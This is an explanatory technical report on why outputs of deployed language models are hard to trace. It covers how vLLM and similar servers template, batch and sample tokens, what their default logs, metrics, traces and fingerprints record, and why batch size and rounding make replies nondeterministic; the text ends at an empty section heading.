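# Why the outputs of deployed language models are hard to trace, and how little server logs reveal about them

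## How a model server turns a request into an answer

A large language model is a program that reads a sequence of text fragments and computes how likely each fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers use such models in chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service systems. These applications send requests to a *model server* (also called an inference server), the software that loads the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, runs many users' requests on them and returns text. When a deployed model gives a strange or unsafe answer, the people responsible try to trace the output back to whatever produced it. They have to work from what the application and the server kept, and a model server keeps very little of what it computes.

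vLLM is a convenient server to look inside, because its code is public. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, calls it the most widely used open-source one and counts 1,918 code changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. At that pace any description of the details ages quickly, but the main stages have been steadier. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, followed a request through the code of August 2025, and the same stages appear in the project's current documentation, vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. The large commercial providers do not publish their servers in this detail, so for them one can only assume a similar path.

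### From a message to token IDs

Suppose a user types "Hello, how are you?" into a chat application that runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The application labels the message with its speaker, puts it in a list, and sends the list over the web with the model's name and a few settings. Many applications also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the top of the list, but this one doesn't.

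A gateway receives the request. In the typical deployment that Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) built for *Beyond Microservices*, the gateway reads the model's name from the web address, and a balancing service sends the request to one of several replicas, identical copies of the model on separate graphics processors (GPUs). vLLM can also do the balancing itself. According to Gordic, it gives each copy a score of four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones, and picks the copy with the lowest score. A copy with two requests waiting and ten running scores 18, so vLLM would choose a copy with none waiting and fifteen running, which scores 15, over it. The counts change within a second, and the values that determined where the request went are lost.

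The model reads one continuous sequence, so the server applies a *chat template*, a rule for joining the messages and any tool definitions, with markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, compares two models trained from the same Mistral base that use different markers. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. If an application offers the model tools, such as a weather lookup, the server includes their definitions in the prompt by default, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*.

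A tokenizer then cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a *token ID*, the integer that stands for it in the model's vocabulary. Hugging Face gives the IDs for a chat that opens with this greeting. Up to the end of the user's message, they are 1, 733, 16289, 28793, 22557, 28725, 910, 460, 368, 28804, 733, 28748, 16289 and 28793. The six from 22557 to 28804 stand for the four words, the comma and the question mark. The other eight come from the template, so the user typed less than half of what the model receives. The server no longer needs the formatted text and drops it by the end of the request.

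### The queue, the batch and the KV cache

The server gives the request an ID, records its arrival time and puts it in a queue. It processes requests in a loop. In each step, the scheduler selects some requests, the GPU runs the model on them, and the server appends one new token to each request and checks whether that request has finished. The requests in one step form a *batch*. New requests join and finished ones leave between steps, so a request may share its first step with thirty others and its next with twenty-eight. The server discards the list of requests in a batch after the step, even though the make-up of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic and occasionally the answer.

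The model first processes all fourteen of the greeting's prompt tokens together, in a step called the *prefill*. The server can split a very long prompt over several steps so that it doesn't delay other requests. Each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the server stores in the *KV cache* because the computation for later tokens needs them. *Decoding* follows, usually with one step per new token. In each step, the model processes only the latest token and uses the cached keys and values for the earlier ones.

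vLLM hands out cache memory in blocks of 16 tokens by default. The greeting's fourteen fit in one block with room for two tokens of the reply, and the third takes a second block. If memory runs short, the scheduler can take away a low-priority request's blocks and recompute their contents later. At the end of the reply the blocks go back to the pool. Their contents survive until another request overwrites them, and if a new request starts with the same tokens before that happens, the server can reuse any full block instead of computing it again.

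Each pass through the model also ends with one long list of numbers per token, called the *hidden state*. The server needs only the last token's hidden state to choose the next token, so after the prefill it throws away the other thirteen. The documentation of an older vLLM sampler lists this as the first step.

### Choosing the next token

From the remaining hidden state the model computes *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in Mistral-7B. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

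pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the application can send with the request. Take a vocabulary of just three possible openings for the reply, with invented logits:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 2.0 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| "Great" | 1.0 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
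| "Hello" | 0.0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

The server then draws a token at random with these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. At temperature 1, the reply opens with something other than "I" about one time in three. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so vLLM treats any temperature below 0.00001 as a request for the token with the highest logit, known as the greedy choice.

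Two further settings shorten the list of tokens before the server draws one. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases the server rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. At temperature 1, a top-k of 2 removes "Hello" and leaves "I" with 0.731 and "Great" with 0.269. A top-p of 0.8 does the same, because "I" has a probability of only 0.665 and "Great" is needed to reach 0.8. At temperature 0.5, the same top-p leaves only "I", so the server always picks it.

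The order of these steps can also affect which tokens stay in the draw. vLLM applies bans, biases and repetition penalties first, then temperature, then top-k and top-p. vLLM Academy's *Chapter 9*, a third-party tutorial, puts top-k before top-p. With k at 2 and p at 0.7, applying top-k first raises the probability of "I" to 0.731, which exceeds the top-p threshold, so only "I" stays in the draw. The reverse order would also keep "Great".

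An application can ask for *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the server computes from the logits. By default, vLLM computes them from the raw logits, before applying any penalties or temperature. At temperature 0.5, it would therefore report −0.408 for "I", the logarithm of 0.665, although "I" had a probability of 0.867 in the actual draw.

The server also may not have applied a setting, even if the request included it. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests for companies that host the Kimi models. A host must pass a check on temperature, top-p and similar settings before the other tests begin.

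For each token, the sampler outputs a single integer, unless the application requested log probabilities. The server discards the logits, the other candidate tokens and the random numbers used in the draw. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports a speed of 118 tokens per second per user for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so a new set of logits replaces the old one about every 8.5 milliseconds. The rate rises to 370 with *speculative decoding*, in which a method that needs less compute drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. The full model accepts or rejects each drafted token by a rule that leaves the overall probabilities unchanged, and the server discards the rejected tokens too.

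### From token IDs back to text

The loop ends when the model produces its end-of-text token, the reply reaches a length limit, or the reply contains a stop string specified by the application. In the last case, the server cuts the reply off just before the stop string, so the model generates slightly more text than the server returns.

The server converts the token IDs back into text and normally returns only the text. This loses information because different token sequences can produce the same string. For example, a word can be one token or two tokens that each hold half of it. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* traces a problem in model training to this ambiguity. Developers who ran stored text through the tokenizer again could get different IDs from the ones the model had produced. vLLM now returns the exact IDs to any client that asks for them, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives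 this rule for training: "never re-encode tokens you've decoded".

For many models, the server then parses the output. Some models write *reasoning text* before their answer, and a parser splits the output into a reasoning field and a content field. Another parser extracts tool calls, which ask the application to run a function. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the tool parser searches only the content field. Dynamo, a serving framework from NVIDIA, also separates the reasoning first. If a model wrote a tool call in its reasoning, the application would therefore never receive it as a call. After parsing, the server drops the raw text. The application receives the fields, the reason the loop stopped, some token counts and any log probabilities it requested.

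### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers monitor a model server through logs, metrics and traces. A *log* records individual events, such as the loading of a model or a GPU error. A *metric* is a number aggregated over many requests, such as the average time to the first token. A *trace* records how long a single request spent in each step, such as queueing, prefill and decoding. The *application record* is separate from these and consists of whatever the program that called the model stores about the call.

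The three kinds of server record come from ordinary software, where a fault usually raises an exception. If a billing program divides by zero, it stops, and the log shows the error, the chain of function calls and the line number, so an engineer can open the file at that line. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and gets "Sydney". The server ran the same functions it would have run for "Canberra", and none of them failed. The request returns status 200, the web's code for success, and its log entries and trace look like those of a correct answer. The code ran correctly and only the numbers passing through it differed, so the engineer has no faulty line to find.

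Requests can also succeed without doing what the caller asked. OpenAI's interface has a setting called "strict", which guarantees that the arguments of a tool call match a declared format. vLLM accepts the setting so that programs that send it do not break, but it ignores the setting and returns a success status (200) without guaranteeing the format.

Server records can fall short even in diagnosing faults in the machinery, which is what they are for. Scheinert and colleagues ran four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and injected 120 faults: overloaded processors, memory leaks, network delays and GPUs held to half their normal power. They gave the records to 24 automatic diagnosis methods. One method that used metrics found the overloaded processor every time. The two that relied on traces almost never ranked the right machine first, and they often picked the gateway, where the delays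 showed up. Nearly all the methods did poorly on the slowed GPU. It produced tokens more slowly, but the standard utilisation figures did not change, and the best method ranked the right machine first in 37% of cases. All the faults affected speed or availability. The researchers "treat served models as interchangeable workloads", which is reasonable for their purpose, so they did not test whether the answers were correct.

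The server's instruments measure its queue, its batches and how full its cache is, rather than the model's *internal state*. That state, also called the model's activations, consists of the numbers that the layers compute on the way from token IDs to logits. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that vLLM and Triton, a server from NVIDIA, concentrate on metrics, logs and traces of the system and hardware, and offer little access to activations. The values one might want include the residual stream (a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its result), the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks that make up each layer, and the logits. Fast attention routines never write out the full table of how strongly each token draws on the earlier ones, so nobody can copy that table without changing the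 routines.

### Four questions about an output

People who ask for a trace of an output may want different things. Some want the exact text that went into the model and the exact text that came out. For the greeting, that means the fourteen input token IDs and the IDs of the reply or, if those are unavailable, the formatted prompt and the unparsed output. The user's message and the answer on the screen are not enough, because the template and any system prompt add text to the message before it reaches the model, and the parsers can alter the output before it reaches the screen.

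Others want to know which model and configuration ran, including the version of the weights, the chat template, the version of the server, and the sampling settings the server actually applied. They can determine few of these from a model's name in an application record.

Engineers try to reproduce an output with a *replay*, in which they run the recorded request again and compare the results. If the temperature was above zero, they need the same random draws. Even with greedy choice, the output may differ, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

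The hardest question is why the model produced the output, and answering the other questions does not answer this one. An engineer could have the full text and every setting, get "Sydney" on every replay, and still not know why Sydney scored higher than Canberra. Finding out requires evidence about the computation inside the model and a way to interpret the numbers in it.

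## What server logs and application traces record by default

Suppose the chatbot that answered "Sydney" runs on vLLM with its default settings. A user complains the next morning, and an engineer opens the server's log. The log has a line for each web request, giving the address the application called and the status code, and periodic lines of averages, such as the rate at which the server processed prompt tokens. It doesn't include the question or the answer. In *How to view the original request in v1*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user of version 0.11.0 reported seeing only the status code and the average prompt throughput, and asked how to log the original request.

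### Request logging in vLLM

Earlier versions of vLLM logged every request unless the operator turned logging off. The guide to version 0.10.0 lists an option called "disable-log-requests", which defaults to "False". According to its guide, version 0.10.1 introduced the opposite option, "enable-log-requests", which also defaults to "False". Upgrading with the default settings therefore stopped the server from logging each request.

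Logging of the model's replies is also off by default and has its own switch. The help text in vLLM 0.10.1 referred to "the input logging that is enabled by default", although the same page listed input logging as off. vLLM later corrected the text to explain that reply logging works only if request logging is also on.

Both switches were still off by default in vLLM's documentation of July 2026. With request logging on at the INFO level, vLLM prints the request's ID, its parameters and any LoRA adapter it used (a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to a particular task). To log the prompt text and token IDs, the operator must also set the level to DEBUG with the environment variable VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL. Operators can also limit how many characters or token IDs vLLM prints per prompt. vLLM keeps the beginning of the prompt, so with a limit of 1,000 characters, the log would often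 contain the start of a long system prompt but not the user's question.

This is easy to get wrong. In *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, another forum thread, a user turned on both switches and tried to set the log level to DEBUG, but still saw only the sampling settings and the reply. The user had written VLLM_LOG_LEVEL, which is not the variable's documented name, and that is probably the whole explanation. The answer in the thread, apparently from a bot, repeated the wrong name and suggested looking for other settings that might be filtering the log. vLLM has an option, also off by default, that stops the server from starting if its check of the environment variables fails, which might have caught the mistake.

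Users can also mistake missing log lines for a fault. After upgrading to version 0.10.2, the user in *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2* no longer saw "Received request" lines. The first reply suggested that the server might be stuck and recommended a restart. The changed default is a much simpler explanation, and a restart would not have helped.

vLLM's default log gives an engineer no way to find a particular successful request, though privacy is a good reason for leaving out users' text. In the source code of May 2026, every request has an ID, which the application sends in a header or vLLM generates at random. If generation fails with an internal error, the server logs the error with that ID. If the request succeeds, the server doesn't log the ID unless request logging is on. With the default settings, an engineer can therefore look up the requests that failed this way, but not the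 one that returned "Sydney". If request logging is on and the application sends and stores its own IDs, the engineer can easily match the application's records to the server's.

### What the metrics can show

vLLM also keeps running totals, which a monitoring program can read from a web address on the server. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists 37 general ones, in three forms. A *counter* only goes up, like the number of tokens the server has generated since it started. A *gauge* gives a current value, such as the number of requests waiting or the share of the KV cache in use. A *histogram* counts how many measurements were at or below each of a series of limits. For the time to the first token, it might have counted 600 requests at 0.1 seconds or less, 950 at half a second or less, 990 at one second or less and 1,000 at five seconds or less. Ten requests therefore took between one and five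 seconds, but the histogram has no information about which ten.

These metrics work well for the problems they were designed for. Suppose the average time to the first token climbs from 0.4 to 2.4 seconds. vLLM has separate histograms for time in the queue and time in prefill. If prefill has stayed at 0.3 seconds and queueing has risen from 0.1 to 2.1, the model is processing prompts as fast as before, but requests are waiting longer to start. A gauge separates requests waiting for capacity from those delayed by a temporary constraint, such as a transfer of cached data. A counter records preemptions, in which the scheduler takes memory away from running requests. If preemptions have also become more frequent, the server is probably short of cache memory.

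An engineer can get this far without reading any prompts. Fault-injection experiments by Scheinert and colleagues support this for overloaded processors but not for slowed GPUs.

An engineer can infer a little about content from some totals. vLLM counts how many prompt tokens it looked up in the cache and how many it found there. Suppose every prompt has 1,600 tokens and begins with the same 1,500-token system prompt. The server reuses only full blocks of 16 tokens, so it can take 93 blocks, or 1,488 tokens, from the cache, which is 93% of the prompt. If someone then edits the application so that each system prompt begins with the current time to the millisecond, the first block differs in nearly every request. Later blocks can't match unless the first one does, so the hit rate falls to about zero. An engineer who sees the drop can infer that the start of the prompt changed and roughly when,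 but the metrics don't include the new wording.

Finish reasons work in a similar way. In sample output from NVIDIA's *vLLM Observability*, 150 requests ended with "stop" and 15 with "length". About 9% of the replies therefore ran into a length limit and may break off mid-sentence, yet vLLM counts them as successfully finished. A jump to 40% after an update could mean that the model had begun to repeat itself or that someone had lowered the limit. An ordinary wrong answer doesn't affect these totals, because a reply that names Sydney as Australia's capital ends with "stop", just as one that names Canberra does.

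Only one counter in the list directly concerns the model's output numbers. It counts requests whose logits include NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero, and would help identify a broken GPU routine. Among the settings that shape an answer, the list includes histograms of the number of replies and the maximum length that applications requested, but none of temperature, top-p or top-k.

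Metrics also have limited time resolution. Prometheus, a widely used program for collecting metrics, typically reads them every 15 to 60 seconds, according to vLLM's *Logging Configuration*. At the 118 tokens per second that vLLM reported for Kimi K3, one reply can advance by about 1,770 tokens between readings 15 seconds apart. Counters and histograms accumulate between readings, but a gauge shows only its value at the moment of reading. If thirty-one requests shared the step that produced "Sydney", Prometheus records that number only if it reads the gauge during that step.

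### Server traces and the fingerprint

vLLM can record a trace for each request, but it sends traces only if the operator gives it an address to send them to. If an application passes along the identifiers that connect its own trace to the server's and tracing is off, the server logs a warning and ignores them. The application's trace then has a single block for the whole call, perhaps 1.9 seconds long, with no division into queueing, prefill and decoding. More detailed traces are available at a price, since vLLM's documentation warns that collecting them may use costly or blocking operations and slow the server.

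Two further options record more detail than ordinary telemetry. One logs the number of requests in prefill and in decoding at every step, along with their token counts and the processor time. This would show the size of a batch but not which requests were in it. The other records the shapes of each layer's inputs and outputs. For the fourteen-token greeting, the input to a layer of Mistral-7B is a table of 14 rows and 4,096 columns. The trace would record those two dimensions but none of the 57,344 numbers in the table. Layer tracing also doesn't work with CUDA graphs, a way of launching many GPU operations at once that vLLM uses by default for speed.

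The *system fingerprint*, a short string that vLLM puts in its responses, is more useful for tracing an answer. According to vLLM's description, the default fingerprint contains the server's version, how the model is split across GPUs (if it is), and the first eight characters of a hash of the engine's configuration. A hash is a short code computed from a longer input, and a change in the input almost certainly changes the code. The configuration includes the model's identity, its quantisation (whether and how its weights are compressed) and the attention method.

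The version alone can matter a good deal. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, listed vLLM 0.29.0 in September 2026. The release notes, *v0.29.0*, report 594 code changes by 277 contributors. Their first highlight is that a rewritten version of the component that runs the model became the default for all models. An operator could upgrade and keep the same weights and settings, but different code could produce the next answer, and the fingerprint would change.

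If two fingerprints differ only in the hash, something in the configuration changed, but the engineer can't tell what unless the operator kept a copy of the configuration with each fingerprint. Two servers with different chat templates can also return the same fingerprint, because the template is set in the web frontend's options and not in the engine's configuration.

According to vLLM's source code, the server adds the fingerprint to responses it sends in one piece but not to streamed responses, where the text appears word by word. The omission saves a little work on each chunk and affects most chat products. Operators can also replace the fingerprint with their own text or remove it.

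### Dynamo and SGLang

Dynamo sits in front of engines such as vLLM and SGLang and coordinates them. NVIDIA's *Logging Reference* describes Dynamo's ordinary log as timestamped events with a severity level, a message, the trace identifier, and the caller's request ID where there is one. These identifiers let an engineer go from a log line to the trace of the same request, which is useful when a request passes through several components.

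Dynamo records the text of requests and responses through a separate channel, called payload records, which operators must enable. Even then, if a chat request fails or someone cancels it, Dynamo keeps the request and omits the response. A user or a safety filter in the application may well cancel a response that starts to look unsafe, and the payload record will then lack the part the user has already read. To investigate such cases, the application has to save the streamed text as it arrives.

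Records can also be lost on the way to storage. Dynamo sends logs and traces to addresses that the operator sets separately. If the operator sets only the traces address, the logs go to a general or default address, and Dynamo can lose them silently if no program is listening there.

Operators can choose to keep only a fraction of traces through *head sampling*, in which the system decides whether to record a request when it starts, before there is an answer. If the operator keeps 1% of traces, an investigator has a 1% chance of finding the trace for a given answer, whether the answer is good or bad. Dynamo exports every trace unless the operator sets a fraction.

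The engines behind Dynamo also have their own logging controls. Raising Dynamo's log level to DEBUG does not change vLLM's, which is set by VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL. Dynamo controls the format and level of SGLang's log by default, but an operator can return that control to SGLang through a setting. SGLang also has a request-logging option, with levels ranging from basic facts about a request to its full input and output. A company that runs both engines behind one gateway could therefore have the text of some conversations and not others, depending on which engine the gateway sent them to.

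### What the application's trace adds

The application has both the request it sent and the response it received, so its trace can fill some of the gaps. Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs, metrics and traces that includes conventions for calls to generative models. These conventions require a tool to record the type of operation and the provider, as well as the name of the requested model if it is available and the seed if the request contains one. They recommend recording the temperature, top-p, top-k, length limit, token counts, finish reason and the name of the model that answered. The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, so a tool should leave them out unless someone asks for them.

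For the greeting in the previous section, a tool that follows these defaults would record a chat call to Mistral-7B-Instruct with fourteen input tokens, the number of output tokens, a finish reason of "stop" and the time the call took, but not the text of the greeting or the reply. The field names can also change between versions. In 2025, version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the provider field and moved the messages into new fields, so a search that covers traces from before and after the change has to check both the old and new fields.

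The token count gives engineers an easy way to check a rebuilt prompt without access to the original text. Suppose an engineer rebuilds a prompt from the stored messages and a copy of the chat template. If the rebuilt prompt has 21 tokens and the trace records 14, the rebuilt prompt is wrong, perhaps because the template has since changed or the engineer added a system prompt that wasn't in the original. A matching count is weaker evidence, because many different prompts have 14 tokens.

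A trace records the sampling settings that the application sent, which may differ from those the server used. By default, vLLM fills in settings missing from the request from a file that came with the model. If that file sets the temperature to 0.5 and the application sends none, the trace will show no temperature, and a reader may assume that the server used 1. In the example with three possible opening words, the reader would then calculate a probability of 0.665 for "I", when it was actually 0.867. The same file can also limit the length of every reply, so an answer may be cut off by a limit the application didn't set. vLLM's request log would show the 0.5 at the INFO level, without including any user text, because the server gives its logger the parameters it has assembled for the engine.

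The table lists what each source records about one request. The first column of records shows what vLLM records by default, the second shows what an operator or client can add by changing options, and the third shows what a trace that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions contains.

| Item | Server default | Server option | Application trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | No | Request log at DEBUG level | Messages before templating, opt-in |
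| Final token IDs | No | Prompt IDs at DEBUG level; exact IDs returned if the client asks | Counts only |
| Output text | No | Reply log | Opt-in |
| Log probabilities | No | Returned if the client asks, for up to 20 tokens per position by default | No |
| Effective sampling settings | No | Request log at INFO level | Only the values the application sent |
| Seed | No | Request log, if the request set one | If the request set one |
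| Weights version | Model identity, inside the fingerprint's hash | Adapter in the request log | Model name |
| Server build | Version in the fingerprint, except in streamed replies | No further detail per request | Fingerprint, if the tool stores it |
| Chat template | No | A web address that may expose the template | No |
| Replica | Only by finding which copy's log has the request | Component name in Dynamo's traces | Address the application called, often a gateway |
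| Batch | Number of running requests at each reading | Request and token counts for every step | No |
| Cache hits | Totals over all requests | Number of cached tokens, returned with the reply | Number of cached tokens, if returned |
| Internal state | No | Shapes of layer inputs and outputs; values need special capture tools | No |

An organisation that turned on everything in the second and third columns would have most of what it needs to answer the first question about an output, which is what went in and what came out. It would still have no list of the other requests in the batch, and its only record of the weights would be a name and a hash of the configuration. The easiest large improvement is probably to turn on the INFO-level request log, which adds an ID and the settings without storing anyone's words.

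The other options differ greatly in how much memory and storage they need. vLLM returns at most 20 log probabilities per position unless the operator raises the limit, and its documentation warns that removing the limit can exhaust the server's memory. Without the limit, a 500-token reply from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 can come with 16 million log probabilities, which take up 64 megabytes at four bytes each. The 500 token IDs take up two kilobytes. A service that handled a million requests a day, each with 3,000 tokens in the prompt and reply combined, could store every token ID in 12 gigabytes a day before compression.

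### Why text is not a full record

Most organisations that store content store it as text, which doesn't determine which token IDs the model generated. A tokenizer always turns the same string into the same IDs, but the model generates tokens one at a time and can produce a word from a different sequence of tokens than the tokenizer would use.

Say that a vocabulary contains " Sydney" with its leading space as a single token, and also the pieces " Syd" and "ney". Given the text, the tokenizer always picks the single token. At the start of the answer, the model gives " Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and " Syd" a probability of 0.02. If it has written " Syd", it continues with "ney" with a probability of 0.90. (The numbers are invented.) The probability of a piece of text is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it:

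P(text) = Σₛ Πₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here s runs over the token sequences that decode to the text, and sₜ is the token at position t. Two sequences decode to "Sydney", with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, which add up to 0.318. When "Sydney" appears in a stored answer, the model wrote it as one token about 94% of the time and as two tokens about 6% of the time, but the stored text is the same in both cases.

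This matters to anyone trying to work backwards from the text to the computation, though not to someone who only wants to know what the user read. Suppose the model generated the text by the rarer route, as two tokens. An engineer who runs the stored answer through the tokenizer gets the single token, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.30. The route actually taken had a probability of 0.018, about one seventeenth of that. If the application had saved log probabilities, there would be two for what now looks like one token, and all the later ones would be misaligned by one position. The numbers inside the model would also be different, since it computes a separate set for every token it reads.

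The retokenisation drift that vLLM described in 2025 arises in the same way during reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program needs the probability of the tokens the model actually wrote. If it uses re-encoded text, it can adjust the probability of " Sydney" as one token when the model wrote it as two. vLLM can now return the exact token IDs, which are just as useful for investigating a deployed system, but the client has to ask for them when it makes the request.

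The same thing can happen in an ordinary conversation, with no engineer involved. When the user sends a second message, a typical chat application sends the whole conversation back as text, including the model's first answer, and the server tokenizes it all again. A word that the model generated as two tokens can come back as one. Suppose the first prompt had fourteen tokens and the answer began with " Syd" and "ney", which became tokens 15 and 16 and completed the first cache block. In the second request, token 15 is " Sydney" and token 16 is whatever came next. The first block no longer matches, so the server cannot reuse any of the cached conversation and has to recompute all of it, which the user may notice only as a slightly longer wait.

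Re-encoding the text also requires the right tokenizer. vLLM lets operators choose the tokenizer separately from the weights, along with its revision and implementation. An investigator who has only the text of a conversation and the name of the model would therefore have to find out which tokenizer, revision and implementation the server was using at the time. Even the right tokenizer can only recover the token sequence it would have produced from that text. If the model generated a different sequence that decodes to the same text, those token IDs exist only if someone saved them.

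## Why the same request may not give the same answer again

If the engineer investigating "Sydney" asks the question again the next morning, she might get "Canberra". The change may be due only to the random draw or to the number of other people using the server.

### Random draws and seeds

In the earlier example at temperature 1, the first word of the reply was "I", "Great" or "Hello" with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so two runs would start with the same word 51% of the time. If a reply had twenty tokens with odds like these, two runs would match in full about once in 700,000 tries.

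The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a fixed sequence. To repeat the draws, an engineer needs the seed and the generator's position in the sequence. If many requests share one generator, that position depends on every earlier draw for any request, and the server's logs don't include it.

A server can avoid this by computing separate noise for each request. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern servers, including vLLM, choose tokens with the Gumbel-max trick. The server adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

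token = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + T · gᵢ)

Here zᵢ and T are again the logit and the temperature, and gᵢ is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly its softmax probability of having the highest total. If the three possible opening words have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and noise of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, their totals at temperature 1 are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the reply opens with "Great". A replay with the same seed gets the same noise and opens with "Great" again.

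SGLang computes this noise from the request's seed with a hash function. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post from the organisation behind SGLang, explains that the usual PyTorch function for random draws can return different tokens when the batch changes. The seed still has to be in the request, and someone has to store it, but even a stored seed may not be enough to reproduce the answer. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues tested seeded requests in SGLang's deterministic mode, which is supposed to make answers repeatable. The output changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy choice or top-p.

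Without a replay, a single logged answer is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. The model might answer "Sydney" nine times in ten or once in ten thousand, and the log entry would look the same. Complaints also tend to be about rare failures. If a service answers a million questions a day and one answer in ten thousand is badly wrong, users get a hundred bad answers daily, and those are the ones they report. Stored log probabilities would only partly help, because they give the probability of one exact wording and the model can name Sydney in many ways.

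### How the order of addition changes a result

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same request often still gives different answers because the logits can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most numbers in rounded form. Language models commonly use a 16-bit format called *bf16*, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.0. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give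 the same result here, although FP32 sums can also depend on order.

GPUs usually keep a running sum in FP32 and round it to bf16 at the end. This rounding removes most of the differences caused by adding numbers in a different order, but a few sums are so close to a rounding boundary that the order changes which bf16 value they round to. A model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes and passes the results through dozens of layers, so some differences reach the logits.

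Small numerical differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Between 8 and 16, bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Suppose exact arithmetic would give "Canberra" a logit of 10.02 and "Sydney" 9.98. Both round to 10.0, and SGLang's sampler breaks the tie by taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, say "Sydney". If a different order of addition moves the sum for "Canberra" from 10.02 to 10.04, it rounds to 10.0625 and the sampler picks "Canberra" instead.

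Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a real model's most likely next word changed between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent bf16 numbers from 16 to 32.

### Why the order depends on other users

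Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, disputes what was for some time the usual explanation for why the same request can get different answers. That explanation was that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and the sums depend on which core finishes first. To test it, Horace He multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU a thousand times, and he got exactly the same bits each time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reports having believed the earlier explanation, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling.

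Horace He attributes this to the *kernels*, the GPU routines that do the arithmetic, which add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. If the server received the same set of requests again and grouped them in the same way, it would compute exactly the same numbers. But a user controls only one of those requests, and the size of the batch changes with traffic from other people. The standard kernels lack *batch invariance*, the property that a request's result doesn't depend on which or how many other requests the kernel processes at the same time.

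Normalisation is the simplest case. Before each main step in a layer, the model divides a token's numbers by the square root of their average square. In Mistral-7B, this requires adding 4,096 squares for each token. If the batch contains 200 tokens, each core can add all the squares for one token. With only two tokens, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial sums. This changes the order of addition even though the token's numbers are the same.

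In matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the model's computing time, each output is also a sum of many products. Kernels cut the table of outputs into tiles and give each tile to one core. A 1,024 by 1,024 table cut into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, but NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 132 cores. To use more of them, a kernel can also split the sums within each tile among several cores. For small batches, it may also switch to different hardware instructions, which can add in a different order.

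In attention, where each token draws on the earlier ones, the order of the sums can also depend on how the server divided up the request. Suppose a kernel works through earlier tokens in blocks of 32. A prompt of 128 tokens takes four blocks. If the first 80 tokens are already in the KV cache and the kernel handles them separately from the other 48, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest. An engineer who sends the same prompt twice to an idle server may get slightly different numbers the second time because the server reused its cache.

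Only the number and length of the other requests in a batch seem to affect a request's results, not their content. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) kept one request fixed and varied the others in its batch, using unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The request's results often changed with the size of the batch, but never with the text of the other requests. Two GPUs of the same model gave identical results, even at different cloud companies.

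Cankaya also found an exception to He's account. Some routines for models with compressed integer weights do add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. On repeated runs, one version of Qwen3-8B gave different log probabilities with one such routine and identical ones with another. Operators using routines that vary in this way can't get an exact replay even if they rebuild the batch.

### How often answers change

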